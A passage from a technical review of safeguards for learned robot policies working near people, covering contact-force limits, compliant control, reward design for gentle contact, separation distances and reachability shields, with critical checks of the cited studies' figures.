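Stopping is still useful in clamping contact because the robot would otherwise keep pressing. *SafePR* (2025) uses limits for the hand of 280 newtons for the transient peak and 140 newtons for sustained force. If the robot lets go quickly enough, the clamping counts as transient and the higher limit applies. Using a linear model of force against speed, *SafePR* estimates that its platform could move at 1.8 to 2.6 metres a second under that limit. In its tests, the robot detected harder clamping sooner but took longer to release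 it, possibly because the robot had sunk in further.

A sensitive detector also stops the robot for harmless bumps, which reduces working time. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) describes how to avoid some of these stops by predicting the force of an impact from a model of the robot and comparing it with the same 280-newton limit. The method assumes one collision at a time and advance knowledge of which obstacles can recoil and which would trap a body part. The test obstacles were buckets, each as heavy as a human arm, that hung from the ceiling and could therefore always recoil. A learned policy working around people would have to distinguish a hand in the air from a hand on a table, which is a much harder perception problem.

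### Making the robot yield

Impedance control makes a robot behave as if a spring and damper connected it to its target position. A person who pushes the arm aside feels a force that grows with the distance. The H1's joint controller works in a similar but simpler way. Admittance control produces similar behaviour by measuring the outside force and moving the robot's target in response, which suits industrial arms that accept only position commands. *Learning Physical Interaction* (2026), a survey of robot learning with touch and force, also lists hybrid control, which combines position control with force control.

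As on the H1, the push still grows if the policy keeps moving its target past the obstacle, so the designer also has to limit how far the target can get ahead of the robot's hand. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and a limit of 3 centimetres, the spring pushes with at most 30 newtons.

Engineers who train policies directly on hardware rely on limits of this kind because a policy makes many bad movements before it makes good ones. *SERL* (2024), a software package for training real robot arms, clips the target position whenever the arm is in contact. In its demonstration, the policy keeps commanding the arm into a hard surface, and the clipping keeps the target close to that surface. Fast movements through free air are not clipped. The plots of position confirm that the clipping works, but they don't show the contact force. The controller in *Learning Sparse Control Tasks from Pixels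 by Latent Nearest-Neighbor-Guided Explorations* (2023) directly caps the spring force at the robot's hand, and pushes back when a joint gets close to its limit.

Rigid industrial arms are harder to make safe because they push against contact as if it were a disturbance. Petit, Ramirez-Alpizar and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Contact-Rich Manipulation Tasks with Rigid Position-Controlled Robots*, trained policies on a real UR3e, the same model of arm as in the handover trials. Before each command, their program checks that the arm can reach the new position, that no joint would move too fast, and that the contact force is within a limit. The first two checks can prevent a bad movement, but the force check only works after the arm has exceeded the limit, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. The program then ignores the command and leaves the arm where it is. That is reasonable when the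 arm is pressing on a wooden board, but if it had pinned somebody's hand, the hand would stay pinned until the training episode ended.

The policy in that study chose the controller's settings as well as the movement. With hybrid control, the learned settings cut the contact force to less than a third of its level with fixed settings when the arm fitted a wooden block over four pins, and to less than half when it inserted a square peg. With impedance control, the fixed settings already did well, and the learned settings did only slightly better. The plots compare single episodes, so they show that large reductions are possible but not how reliably they occur.

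Low stiffness can also keep a robot from finishing its task. Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2024), in *SRL-VIC*, had a Franka arm push a peg through a maze by touch alone. The policy picked its next step, up to 3 centimetres along each axis, and a stiffness between 300 and 1,000 newtons per metre. A second network predicted the risk of each action, and a third took over when the risk was high. In simulation, a version with its stiffness fixed at 300 broke the force limit least often, but it got stuck behind the heavy balls in the maze. At that stiffness, a 3-centimetre step produces only 9 newtons. The version that could vary its stiffness became stiffer when it met an obstacle and stayed soft sideways. After training, it completed all 100 simulated runs without a violation, which by the rule of three is still consistent with a violation rate of up to about 3%.

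On the real arm, Zhang and colleagues' policy got through the maze in four of five attempts, and in all six after they retrained it with noisy sensor readings. The paper doesn't state its force limit in newtons, so we can't tell whether a run that stayed within the limit would have been safe for a person's hand.

Many learned policies, including those of most humanoids, output only position targets. *Learning Force-Reactive Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (2026) points out that when a target moves a given distance into a surface, the robot's contact force depends on the surface's stiffness, which the robot doesn't know. A target 1 centimetre below the surface might produce a light touch on a pillow and a hard push on a wall. The paper's humanoid controller therefore measures the force at each hand and keeps shifting the target until the measured force matches the commanded one.

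### Rewarding gentle contact

ContactRL, a handover policy by Mulkana and colleagues, uses training to limit contact force. It learned in a simulator to bring a UR3e's gripper to a small object on a flat 0.5-kilogram plate that represented a human palm. The reward includes force, but the paper lists only the positions of the gripper and hand and the gripper's velocity as observations. Based on that list, the policy can learn to make contact gently, but it can't detect that it is pressing too hard and ease off.

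The reward adds up four terms, each with its own weight:

- **Reach:** minus the distance to the hand at each step, and a bonus of 500 for reaching the object.
- **Safety:** nothing without contact, a positive amount for contact below 50 newtons and a negative amount above it.
- **Jerk:** a term meant to discourage sudden changes in step size.
- **Proximity:** a reward for large steps far from the hand, which favours smaller ones close to it.

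The paper writes the safety term as two formulas, one for forces below the limit and one for forces above it. Both simplify to 50 − F_N, where F_N is the force on the palm, so an increase from 49 to 51 newtons lowers the reward exactly as much as an increase from 9 to 11. At the final weights, the first two terms give each step that makes contact a reward of 500 + 2(50 − F_N). A contact at 100 newtons still receives 400 points out of a possible 600, and the sum only turns negative above 300 newtons. The policy therefore learns to prefer gentle contact, but if it can't reach the object gently, a hard contact still receives more reward than no contact.

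Adding the safety term to the reach term cut the share of simulated attempts that exceeded 50 newtons from 52% to 13% without slowing the policy. Doubling the weight on safety made its movements too cautious. The jerk term evened out the speeds, but the policy still approached the hand too abruptly. Violations fell to 0.2%, with a median peak force below 10 newtons, only when the proximity term was added too. Three quarters of the improvement came from penalising force directly. Much of the rest seems to have come from teaching the arm to slow down near the hand, which an engineer could also have specified as a speed rule.

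Mulkana and colleagues compared the result with constrained policy optimization (CPO) and SAC-Lagrangian, two established ways to train a policy while holding a cost under a limit:

| Policy | Success | Mean force (N) | Violation rate | Jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContactRL | 87.2% | 9.9 ± 14.7 | 0.20% | 931 |
| CPO | 33.3% | 6.1 ± 44.0 | 2.41% | 1,355 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 55.6% | 14.8 ± 29.6 | 0.20% | 3,924 |

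ContactRL succeeded far more often and moved more smoothly. However, its violation rate was the same as SAC-Lagrangian's, so the abstract's claim that it outperforms constrained methods holds for task performance but not for this measure of safety. CPO had the lowest average force but by far the largest spread, which suggests many light contacts and a few very hard ones.

The violation rates are uncertain. The paper reports one violation by ContactRL in 1,000 episodes, which would be 0.1%, but its table gives 0.20%, or one in 500. If the episodes are independent, one violation in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.5%, and one in 500 with a rate of up to about 0.9%. The simulated forces are also approximate. The simulator apparently runs at 60 steps a second, so each step lasts about 17 milliseconds. The force of a blow to a free hand might peak within 7 milliseconds, and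 a simulator with such long steps can't reproduce the shape of that peak.

### Does the energy cap hold force below 50 newtons?

Mulkana and colleagues added a filter to the real arm that caps the kinetic energy of the robot's hand at 0.30 joules, which corresponds to 0.80 metres a second for an assumed mass of 0.93 kilograms. If the policy commands a higher speed, the filter scales the command down without changing its direction. The researchers chose the 0.30-joule limit empirically and argue that it keeps contact force below 50 newtons.

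The standard's spring formula, F = √(2KT), doesn't support that. With the usual hand stiffness, 0.30 joules gives a peak of about 212 newtons if the hand can't recoil. If it can, the peak is still about 125 newtons, even with the simulator's light 0.5-kilogram hand. To keep the force on a trapped hand below 50 newtons, the cap would have to be 0.017 joules, or 0.19 metres a second for the same mass. Alternatively, the hand would have to be 18 times softer than the standard assumes, and the spring model, though crude, isn't that far off.

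A peak of 212 newtons would be within the standard's 280-newton limit for a brief blow to the hand, so the cap might protect adequately against injury, even though it doesn't guarantee that forces stay within the paper's own limit. This depends on whether 0.93 kilograms is the right mass. The paper labels it as the mass of the UR3e and its gripper but doesn't derive it, and it is close to the mass of the gripper alone. If it is only the gripper's mass, it leaves out the arm's reflected mass.

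The omission could make a large difference to the peak force. At 0.80 metres a second, an effective mass of 1.6 kilograms is enough to produce a peak force of 280 newtons on a trapped hand. A Franka arm typically has an effective mass of 3 to 6 kilograms. The UR3e is smaller, and nobody has published its reflected mass in the handover posture, but that mass would have to be unusually low for the total to stay below 1.6 kilograms. At 3 kilograms, the capped arm would carry almost 1 joule of kinetic energy, and the peak force would be about 380 newtons. Because the proof that the filter enforces its energy limit takes the mass as given, it can be correct and still provide little assurance about contact force.

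Mulkana and colleagues compared runs with and without the filter only in simulation. Over 100 episodes, the policy alone showed small oscillations and occasional late bursts of speed, which the filter smoothed out. Some of the excess speed came from random noise they had added to the policy's actions to imitate real conditions. How often the policy would exceed the cap on the real arm is unknown.

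### The 360 handovers

The forces in the real handovers were much lower than the cap, with most peaks under 3 newtons and none reaching 10. The cylinder and a screw produced the highest typical forces, and a cube the lowest. When the robot had to come in closer, the forces rose for every object.

These are the best published measurements of a learned policy deliberately touching people's hands, and they are reassuring for this task. They are weaker evidence about which safeguard kept the forces low. Rearranging the spring formula, with the paper's mass and the standard's stiffness, gives a rough contact speed of 4 centimetres a second for a 10-newton peak. Human skin is softer under a light touch, but even if the palm were ten times softer, the speed would be only about 12 centimetres a second, far below the cap of 80. The filter was therefore almost certainly not intervening at the moment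 of contact. The low forces must have had another cause, such as the policy's slow approach or the participants.

The participants' caution and their small hand adjustments may have contributed a lot, because the arm's largest average error, 4.2 centimetres, was vertical, the direction in which it presses on the hand. The UR3e follows position commands stiffly, so if its target is 4 centimetres below a palm resting on a table, it will press hard, whereas a palm held in the air can move down with it. Nobody tested a resting hand or a participant who was looking away.

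The force sensor would also miss a pinch. It is in the robot's wrist, behind the gripper, and measures how hard the gripper pushes on the person's palm. If the gripper's two fingers closed on a fingertip or a fold of skin, they would press with equal force from opposite sides, and the forces would cancel out at the wrist. Because this robot picks screws out of people's palms, it is at least as likely to injure someone by pinching as by pushing.

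Finally, the study had twelve participants, but its analysis fits only eight. When every participant tries every condition, the second degrees-of-freedom figure equals the number of conditions minus one, times the number of people minus one. The paper reports F(4, 28) for the five objects and F(1, 7) for the two hand positions, where twelve people would give 44 and 11. Perhaps four people's data were incomplete, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. The discrepancy doesn't change the highest force measured, but it means the comparisons rest on a sample a third smaller than it appears.

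### Humanoids that give way

A handover has one point of contact. A humanoid that hugs someone or helps them out of a chair touches them with its hands, forearms and shoulders at once. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *GentleHumanoid*, trained a policy for this on the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motor-driven joints. They imagine a spring and damper pulling each shoulder, elbow and hand toward its place in the planned motion:

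f = K_p (x_target − x) + K_d (v_target − v)

Here *x* and *v* are the position and velocity of that part of the arm. Without a limit, the force grows as the arm falls behind the motion. The researchers therefore shrink it whenever it exceeds a threshold τ:

f_limited = min(1, τ/‖f‖) · f

The force keeps its direction, and its size never exceeds τ. In training, τ changes every five seconds to a new value between 5 and 15 newtons, and the policy receives the current value as an input. An operator can therefore make the robot softer or firmer without retraining the policy. The stiffness K_p is τ divided by 0.05 metres, so the spring force reaches the limit when the arm is 5 centimetres behind its target.

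This equation governs an imaginary arm in the simulator and doesn't impose a hard limit on the real robot's force. Training rewards the policy for moving as that arm would, with a further penalty only when the force exceeds τ by more than 10 newtons. On the real G1, the policy sends joint targets 50 times a second to ordinary spring-like joint controllers, and nothing checks the resulting force. The policy has no force sensor, so it has to infer contact from the recent history of its joint angles and commands. The safeguard is therefore a training method, even though it produces a compliant robot.

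Lu and colleagues compared GentleHumanoid with two other policies by pushing the G1's wrist with a handheld force gauge. Resistance peaked at 24.59 newtons with a motion-tracking policy trained without outside forces. It peaked at 51.14 newtons with a policy trained to keep tracking its motion under pulls of up to 30 newtons at the hands, and the robot's torso shifted before its arm did. With GentleHumanoid set to 10 newtons, the arm gave way at around that force in several postures. The difference is large enough to be convincing, although the paper gives only one peak for each comparison policy and doesn't report how much the results varied over repeated pushes.

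Next, the robot hugged a mannequin covered with pressure-sensing pads, first in the right place and then deliberately off-centre. At the same 10-newton setting, GentleHumanoid kept the forces moderate and steady in both cases. The other two policies produced higher and less predictable forces or failed to hold the hug. With GentleHumanoid's limit set to 5 newtons, the robot could also carry a balloon. Under the other policies, it squeezed the balloon until it lost its balance and dropped it.

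Real forces sometimes exceeded the limit by 1 to 3 newtons, which Lu and colleagues attribute to differences between the simulator and the real robot. This excess is trivial for an adult's back. More importantly, the threshold τ applies to each of the six contact points separately, so the total squeeze in a hug can be several times τ. The threshold also covers only the force with which the arm pulls toward its target. Simulated contacts act as springs whose force builds up from zero, so the policy gets little practice with sudden blows, and an arm that swings into somebody's face hits with its full momentum whatever the value of τ. The team also tested hugs with people of different heights and builds and describes them as comfortable, but it reports forces only from the gauge and the mannequin.

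The policy trained under strong pulls was the stiffest of the three. If a policy loses reward whenever it strays from its planned motion, pulling on it during training teaches it to resist. In *CompliantBot*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found the same effect and designed their training to counter it. They temporarily attach a virtual spring to a random part of a simulated G1. While the spring pulls, they switch off the usual reward for following the motion and instead reward the policy for reducing the force in the spring. When the pull ends, they restore the usual reward, so the robot learns to return to its task. Designers can also set a target force above zero, which makes the robot resist the pull more.

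The comparison tested each policy in 224 simulated situations, with pulls of 5 and 10 newtons at seven places on the body. SoftMimic, in the table, is a policy other researchers trained to copy motions that already include yielding.

| Policy | Movement with a steady pull (cm) | Mean load from a soft spring (N) | Steady-pull trials completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary motion tracking | 10.0 | 7.04 | 97.5% |
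| Ordinary rewards, trained with pulls | 6.8 | 7.06 | 97.3% |
| CompliantBot | 18.8 | 6.56 | 99.8% |
| GentleHumanoid | 13.4 | 6.89 | 95.3% |
| SoftMimic | 21.7 | 6.95 | 90.9% |

CompliantBot moves almost twice as far with a steady pull as the ordinary policy and falls less often, but the load from the spring drops by only 7%. The spring is anchored to a fixed point while the robot continues its motion, so the robot can move well aside and still stretch it. In a walking test with a spring on the wrist, the load fell by 24%, from 13.5 to 10.3 newtons. Distance moved improves more than load, but load is closer to what a person would feel, and it differs little across all five policies.

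Li and colleagues show a real G1 raising its arm when someone pulls its wrist, stepping sideways when they pull harder, and backing up when they pull its torso. These hardware demonstrations include no force readings, so the reductions in load are simulated results. The robot yields in whatever direction it senses a pull, and the researchers note that it has no information about obstacles around it. It could therefore step onto one person while yielding to another.

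The most ambitious trials with people have the least force data. In *VLM-Guided Contact Retargeting and Generative Partner Modeling for Humanoid-Human Interaction*, Shibata, Amaya and colleagues (2026) trained a G1 to hug, shake hands, high-five, link arms and pat someone on the back, using only its own camera and joint sensors. In simulation, the policy received full reward for contact between 5 and 50 newtons. Above 50 newtons, the reward fell gradually, to half at about 64, and never became a penalty for an intended contact. This force reward had a tenth of the weight of the reward for touching the right spot. As with ContactRL, a hard contact in the right place earned more reward than no contact.

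The real robot succeeded in 31 of 50 trials with a human partner, including 8 of 10 hugs. For handshakes and high-fives, success meant only that the robot reacted and brought its hand within about 15 centimetres of the partner's. Shibata and colleagues report no forces from these trials, so the 5-to-50-newton band remains a training goal that nobody has checked on the real robot. They also leave for future work how the robot could safely end a hug when the partner pulls away.

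## Slowing or stopping as a person comes near

Speed and separation monitoring relies on sensors that measure where people are, and is meant to stop the robot before anyone can reach it. People may touch the robot once it has stopped, whereas force limits allow contact while it is moving.

A fixed speed cap is simpler because the robot moves at the same low speed whether the room is empty or crowded. The cap needs no sensor to detect people, so it can't fail because a camera missed someone. According to Novak and colleagues, companies keep people and robots apart with fences, light curtains and laser scanners, and limit contact by monitoring the robot's speed, force and joints. One workstation can use both approaches. In a simulated example, a planning program they trained put a fence on one side of the robot to keep out passers-by and limited the tool's speed to reduce the remaining hazards.

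### The separation distance

ISO/TS 15066 defines the smallest permissible distance between a person and any moving part of the robot as a sum of six terms:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- **S_h:** the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and brakes
- **S_r:** the distance the robot covers before it starts to brake
- **S_s:** the robot's braking distance
- **C:** how far a body part can enter the sensor's field before the sensor detects it
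- **Z_d:** the error in the person's measured position
- **Z_r:** the error in the robot's measured position

Suppose a person walks toward the robot at 1.6 metres a second, the usual assumption for walking speed. The robot moves toward the person at 1 metre a second, takes 0.1 seconds to react, and then brakes for 0.3 seconds. In those 0.4 seconds, the person covers 0.64 metres. The robot covers 0.10 metres while reacting and 0.15 while braking. Allowing another 0.10 metres for measurement error and intrusion, the required separation is 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.99 metres.

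Each extra tenth of a second before braking adds 26 centimetres to the required distance, because both the person and the robot keep moving. If the robot could react only when a policy such as π0 processed its next camera image, up to 0.8 seconds later, the required distance would be 2.81 metres. Slowing down shortens the distance a lot, and at 0.25 metres a second, with the same brakes, the robot in the example needs only about 0.41 metres. It can therefore slow down when someone comes within a metre or so and keep working unless they come much closer.

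Svarny and colleagues tested several versions of this on their KUKA arm, using a depth camera and software that locates points on the body such as the nose and wrists. The arm took 0.1 seconds to react and 0.43 seconds to brake from 1 metre per second, which gave a separation distance of 1.17 metres. Because the software tracks only points, they added allowances for the parts of the body and robot around each one. The robot then stopped at distances of 1.28 to 1.38 metres between the points.

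The robot repeated a mock pick-and-place task 20 times under each arrangement. Among the arrangements that detected people, it finished soonest when it slowed to 0.42 metres a second for any nearby body part and stopped only for the head. The slowdown began at 1.33 metres and the stop at 0.60 metres, before the allowances. The robot took longer with a simple zone around its base, because that zone has to include the arm's 0.8-metre reach, which made the robot stop for people almost 2 metres from the base.

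Svarny and colleagues point out that the camera was not safety-rated and that anything blocking its view could make the software misjudge where a person is. The software discarded detections with a confidence below 0.6 because many were false. This avoids needless stops, but some discarded detections may be real people, and a safeguard should err toward stopping.

### Why 0.25 metres a second is not always safe

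The best-known fixed cap is 0.25 metres a second. *Expectable Motion Unit* (2021) describes it as the general safety limit for teaching a collaborative robot its movements. The reduced-speed mode in the draft of ISO 10218-2 uses the same figure.

Whether contact at that speed is safe depends on the robot's mass. At 0.25 metres a second, a robot with an effective mass of *m* kilograms carries *m*/32 joules. Each of the energy limits for clamping contact therefore corresponds to a largest permissible mass:

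| Clamping contact | Energy limit (J) | Largest effective mass at 0.25 m/s (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt, chest | 1.6 | 51 |
| Blunt, hand | 0.49 | 16 |
| Blunt, face | 0.11 | 3.5 |
| Sheet, any body part | 0.11 | 3.5 |
| Wedge, any body part | 0.05 | 1.6 |
| Edge, any body part | 0.02 | 0.6 |

The 4-kilogram robot in the earlier example is too heavy to touch a person's face safely, or to touch any part of the body with a sharp shape. A 60-kilogram mobile robot carries 1.9 joules at this speed, which exceeds even the limit for the chest if the robot pins someone to a wall. Slightly exceeding the limit for a blunt shape may cause only pain, but exceeding the limit for a sharp tool may cut someone.

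The cap also slows the robot when nobody is near, and a cap low enough for sharp tools would slow it further. Both are reasons to adjust the speed to where people are and what the robot is carrying.

### Checking each movement in advance

A fixed separation distance assumes that the robot is moving at top speed straight toward the person. A reachability shield instead checks the movement the robot is about to make. Reachability analysis means calculating every state that a system could get into within a given time. Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, adapted an existing shield of this kind to reinforcement learning. Their policy chose new target joint angles five times a second. The shield ran 250 times a second and went through these steps:

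1. Plan a short movement toward the policy's target, lasting one 4-millisecond step.
2. Append a braking path that brings the robot to a full stop along the same route.
3. Enclose every place that each part of the robot could occupy, until it has stopped, in capsules (cylinders with rounded ends).
4. Do the same for each part of the person's body, assuming that it can move in any direction at up to 2 metres a second.
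5. If no robot capsule touches a human capsule, carry out the short movement. Otherwise, follow the braking path from the last successful check.

Each check took about half a millisecond on a laptop. Frequent checks let the robot work closer to people, because a shield that checked only once per 0.2-second policy action would have to allow for another 40 centimetres of human movement. The robot must still keep some distance, because under the study's joint limits a joint at full speed needs about 0.23 seconds to stop, and a person can cover about 45 centimetres in that time.

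The proof of safety is by induction. The robot starts at rest, which counts as safe. Suppose that at some step it has a verified braking path. If the next check succeeds, the robot makes its short movement and has a new verified braking path. If the check fails, the robot follows the old path, which is free of collisions all the way to a stop. In both cases it can still stop safely, so the same argument applies to every later step. The proof doesn't depend on how good the policy is, so it holds even for an untrained network that outputs random targets.

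The shield depends on the assumptions that no part of the person's body moves faster than a given speed, that errors and delays in measuring the person's pose stay within known bounds, and that the robot brakes as planned. Thumm and Althoff assumed that the robot's controller follows the path exactly, while later versions of the shield allow for a bounded error.

The assumption about how fast people move is probably the easiest to violate. Thumm and Althoff took 2 metres a second from ISO 13855, the standard on how fast people approach machinery, but the later SARA shield uses 1.6 from the same standard. If someone lunges at 3 metres a second and the shield is set for 1.6, their hand can move 56 centimetres further in 0.4 seconds than the shield allows for, and the proof does not cover that case.

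### What the shield did in simulation

Thumm and Althoff tested the shield on a simulated six-joint arm mounted on a workbench. A simulated person walked up to the bench and used a wrench, following a recording of a real person's movements. When the arm had to reach random goals, the policy without a shield hit the person in about 20% of episodes. With the shield, there were no collisions while the robot was moving. About 10% of the shielded episodes ended because the person walked into the stationary robot, which doesn't count as a failure of the shield. Both policies reached the goal about 65% of the time.

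In a harder task, the person stood in the robot's way. The unshielded policy collided in nearly every episode during the first half of training and in about a quarter of them later. It never learned to get around the person, but the shielded policy did, apparently because collisions didn't cut its training episodes short.

Each training run had 6,000 episodes, and by the rule of three, no collisions in that many episodes puts the collision rate below 0.05%. But every episode used the same recording, with small changes to its position and starting time. The simulation also gave the shield accurate measurements of the person. The result therefore shows that the software works when its assumptions hold, but not whether they hold around real people.

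*Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2024) builds the shield into eight simulated tasks so that other researchers can train policies with it. Thumm and colleagues tested six of the tasks on a simulated Schunk arm. The policies learned to reach for a target and to pick up and place objects, with nearly 100% success in one version of the pick-and-place task. They did less well at lifting an object together with a person and at handing over an object. None learned to take an object from a person or to stack blocks with a person.

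A handover is impossible if the robot must stop before every contact. *Human-Robot Gym* therefore has a mode in which the robot slows to 5 millimetres a second before it could touch someone. At that speed, a robot with an effective mass of 4 kilograms has a kinetic energy of about one ten-thousandth of the limit for blunt contact with the hand. This makes the mode safe, but it is hardly practical because the robot needs 20 seconds to move 10 centimetres.

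### Learned policies under the shield on real robots

Learned policies have since run under such shields on real arms. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023), in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies in simulation to reach for a target near a person, then ran them on a Schunk LWA 4P arm. They report that the shielded policy consistently completed the task, and they include a video of the runs. They give no count of hardware runs, stops or contacts, so the demonstration shows that a shielded policy can work on a real robot but not how reliably. *Human-Robot Gym* cites the same tests as its evidence of real-world use.

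The 2023 work was mainly about avoiding unnecessary braking. In simulation, the shield triggered its braking path in 2.5% of the policy's steps. In a separate navigation task, penalising the policy for each intervention was hard to tune, because a small penalty had no effect and one ten times larger taught the policy to avoid interventions at the expense of its task. Thumm and colleagues had more success replacing a risky action before it could trigger the shield, either with a randomly chosen action that passed the check or with a nearby target. This cut interventions to about 0.25% of steps, with little or no loss in performance.

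In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) applied a reachability shield to diffusion policies, which learn from demonstrations and generate actions by gradually removing noise from a random sequence. If a safeguard pushes the robot sideways to avoid a person, the robot may end up in a position that no demonstration covered. Their shield therefore only brakes the robot along the path the policy has already generated. They tested it in simulation and in three real tasks with people, and report that it preserved the policies' success rates and beat safeguards that react to nearby obstacles, such as control barrier functions, by up to 68% in task success. This is the best evidence so far that a reachability shield and a learned policy can work together on hardware, although task success doesn't measure how often people get hurt.

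Predicting further ahead can also help a robot move around obstacles more smoothly. In *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026), a filter based on reachability corrected a learned policy on a Franka arm 0.9 to 2.1 seconds before the arm was closest to an obstacle. A filter based only on distance acted about 0.1 seconds before, and the arm moved more jerkily. The arm didn't hit the obstacle with either filter, so the hardware test showed no difference in collisions.

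### Allowing contact if it is slow enough

The SARA shield, the safeguard behind the table of energy limits by body part, does not always require a complete stop. If the robot's capsules could meet a person's, the shield checks whether the contact could clamp a body part. Clamping is possible if the person could also be touching a table, a wall or another part of the robot. The shield rules out clamping if the gap is wider than the body part or if the whole robot link is moving away from the surface. It then compares the robot's kinetic energy with the limit for that body part, tool shape and type of contact. If the energy is too high, the robot follows its last verified braking path.

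For this version, Thumm and colleagues also assume that the person doesn't actively move into a hurtful contact, so the two never meet faster than the robot is moving. Other methods that limit contact energy usually assume the same, but this is optimistic. If the robot moves at 0.5 metres a second and someone swings an arm toward it at 1.6, they meet at 2.1 metres a second, with nearly 18 times the energy that the robot's speed alone would produce.

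Even a careful person may jerk or flinch into the robot without meaning to. *Expectable Motion Unit* describes an experiment on such movements, in which seated participants took a quiz on a tablet while a robot arm approached and stopped between 25 and 0 centimetres in front of the tablet. A shield that assumes a person won't move into the robot needs this kind of data.

To see how much work a robot gets done under different safeguards, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, next to a stationary robot. Each task lasted three minutes, which gave 30 trials. They then replayed the recordings in simulation while a robot followed a scripted pick-and-place path. The table shows how much of the path the robot completed with a blunt tool, compared with a robot that ignored people:

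| Safeguard | Progress (%) |
|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8 ± 10.7 |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5 ± 8.5 |
| Dynamic separation: brake at the last safe moment | 59.2 ± 19.7 |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5 ± 13.8 |
| SARA, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3 ± 13.1 |
| Limit speed by reflected mass | 83.4 ± 3.4 |
| SARA | 92.6 ± 6.3 |

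SARA's result was almost the same with sharp tools, because most possible contacts were free contacts, which have fairly high limits. Distinguishing free contact from clamping added about ten percentage points.

The simple zones in this comparison seem too small. Their distances of 1.17 and 0.73 metres match those that Svarny and colleagues calculated from the nearest moving part of the robot. For a zone around the base, they added the arm's reach of 0.8 metres. Without that addition, a person 1.2 metres from the base could be only 0.4 metres from an outstretched gripper. A correctly sized stop zone would have left the robot with even less working time than 6.8%, so SARA's advantage is real. But the stop zone used in the comparison isn't provably safe, although Thumm and colleagues list it as such.

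The reported p-values, around 10⁻¹¹, were calculated as if trials by the same person were independent. SARA beat dynamic separation in every trial, and if each of the six people is counted only once, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 64. That is still reasonable evidence of a large effect, but it comes from six people in one laboratory.

Because people may behave differently around a moving robot, Thumm and colleagues repeated the comparison on a real Schunk arm while a user, tracked by motion capture, did the tasks beside it. The robot made 93.7% of its unshielded progress with SARA and 55.9% with dynamic separation, close to the simulated results. The robot again followed a scripted path, so the test measured how much time the shield saves but not how it affects a learned policy.

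### Testing the contacts

Thumm and colleagues tested the shield's energy limits in two experiments with instruments in place of people. In the first, the robot pressed on a certified force-measuring device. They took five measurements for each combination of four tool shapes and the stiffness of five body parts, 100 in all. No force exceeded its limit. The limits for sharp shapes came from the spring formula, which gives about 55 newtons for an edge clamping a hand.

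These measurements are good evidence that the robot slows down enough once the shield has identified a clamping contact. They don't show that the shield would identify one, because the researchers entered the person's position by hand so that the shield always expected clamping at the sensor. The test therefore left out errors in tracking the person, which would be a likely cause of failure in practice.

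In the free-contact tests, the robot struck a pendulum whose mass ranged from 1.1 to 6.1 kilograms. The researchers set the shield to five energy limits between 0.1 and 0.7 joules and made five contacts for each combination of mass and limit. The pendulum's energy, calculated from how high it swung, never exceeded the limit.

This test can't rule out that the robot carried more energy than the limit allowed. Thumm and colleagues argue from conservation of energy that the robot's energy can't have exceeded the pendulum's, but conservation implies only that the pendulum can't gain more energy than the robot supplies, and it usually gains less. In a perfectly elastic collision, the lightest pendulum would take up only about two thirds of the kinetic energy of a robot with an effective mass of 4.3 kilograms. In a perfectly inelastic collision between equal masses, it would take up only a quarter.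 The researchers suspect that the contact wasn't fully elastic at higher speeds. Measuring the robot's speed just before impact would settle the question.

### Ordinary cameras instead of motion capture

Motion capture works well in a laboratory, but few workplaces could install it. Cameras are cheaper but lose sight of people more easily. *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes an assembly setup with two depth cameras, one above and one to the side, because people and robots often block the view when they work close together. The UR5e arm ran at no more than 30% of its top speed. *Learning Fast, Tool aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots* (2025) tests a harder arrangement, with a single depth camera beside an Indy7 arm and a learned system that moves the arm out of the way instead of just stopping it.

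Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, connected the SARA shield to an ordinary depth camera on a Franka arm. One neural network finds the person's joints in the image, and another predicts where they will be over the next 0.4 seconds. The system draws a sphere around each predicted joint and sets its size using conformal prediction, which measures past errors on separate data and makes the sphere large enough to contain the joint in a chosen share of cases, here 99.99%. The typical sphere has less than a seventh of the volume needed if a joint could move at 2 metres a second in any direction, so the robot can work closer to people.

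On the real arm, the robot stopped before the operator could reach it in all tested instances. The paper doesn't give their number, so there is no way to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. Instead, the researchers estimated the rate of dangerous failures from recorded human movements and simulated robot positions. The shield makes 900,000 checks an hour. The chance that a prediction misses some part of the person was at most 1.3%. To find how often a miss would lead to a collision, they placed the failed predictions at random around a simulated robot 265 billion times, and four placements were dangerous. Allowing for chance, that puts the probability at no more than about 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹. Multiplying the three numbers gives

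900,000 × 0.013 × 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures an hour,

just inside the range for performance level d.

The stated 99.999% confidence covers only sampling error. The 265 billion placements reuse fewer than 500 failed predictions, all from recordings of one test subject. The researchers also removed movements faster than 2 metres a second. The recordings came from two fixed cameras, while the real robot used a single depth camera, so the estimate applies to a different sensor arrangement.

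The estimate also depends on how long people spend in the robot's path. In the simulation, the person was there for 2.3 minutes an hour. Somebody who worked there for the full hour would have about 26 times the exposure. If the risk rose in proportion, the bound would be about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, which corresponds to level a. Thumm and colleagues say that their number is necessary but not sufficient for level d. The system has only one channel, so no second sensor or computer can take over after a fault, and the standard also sets requirements for self-tests and software.

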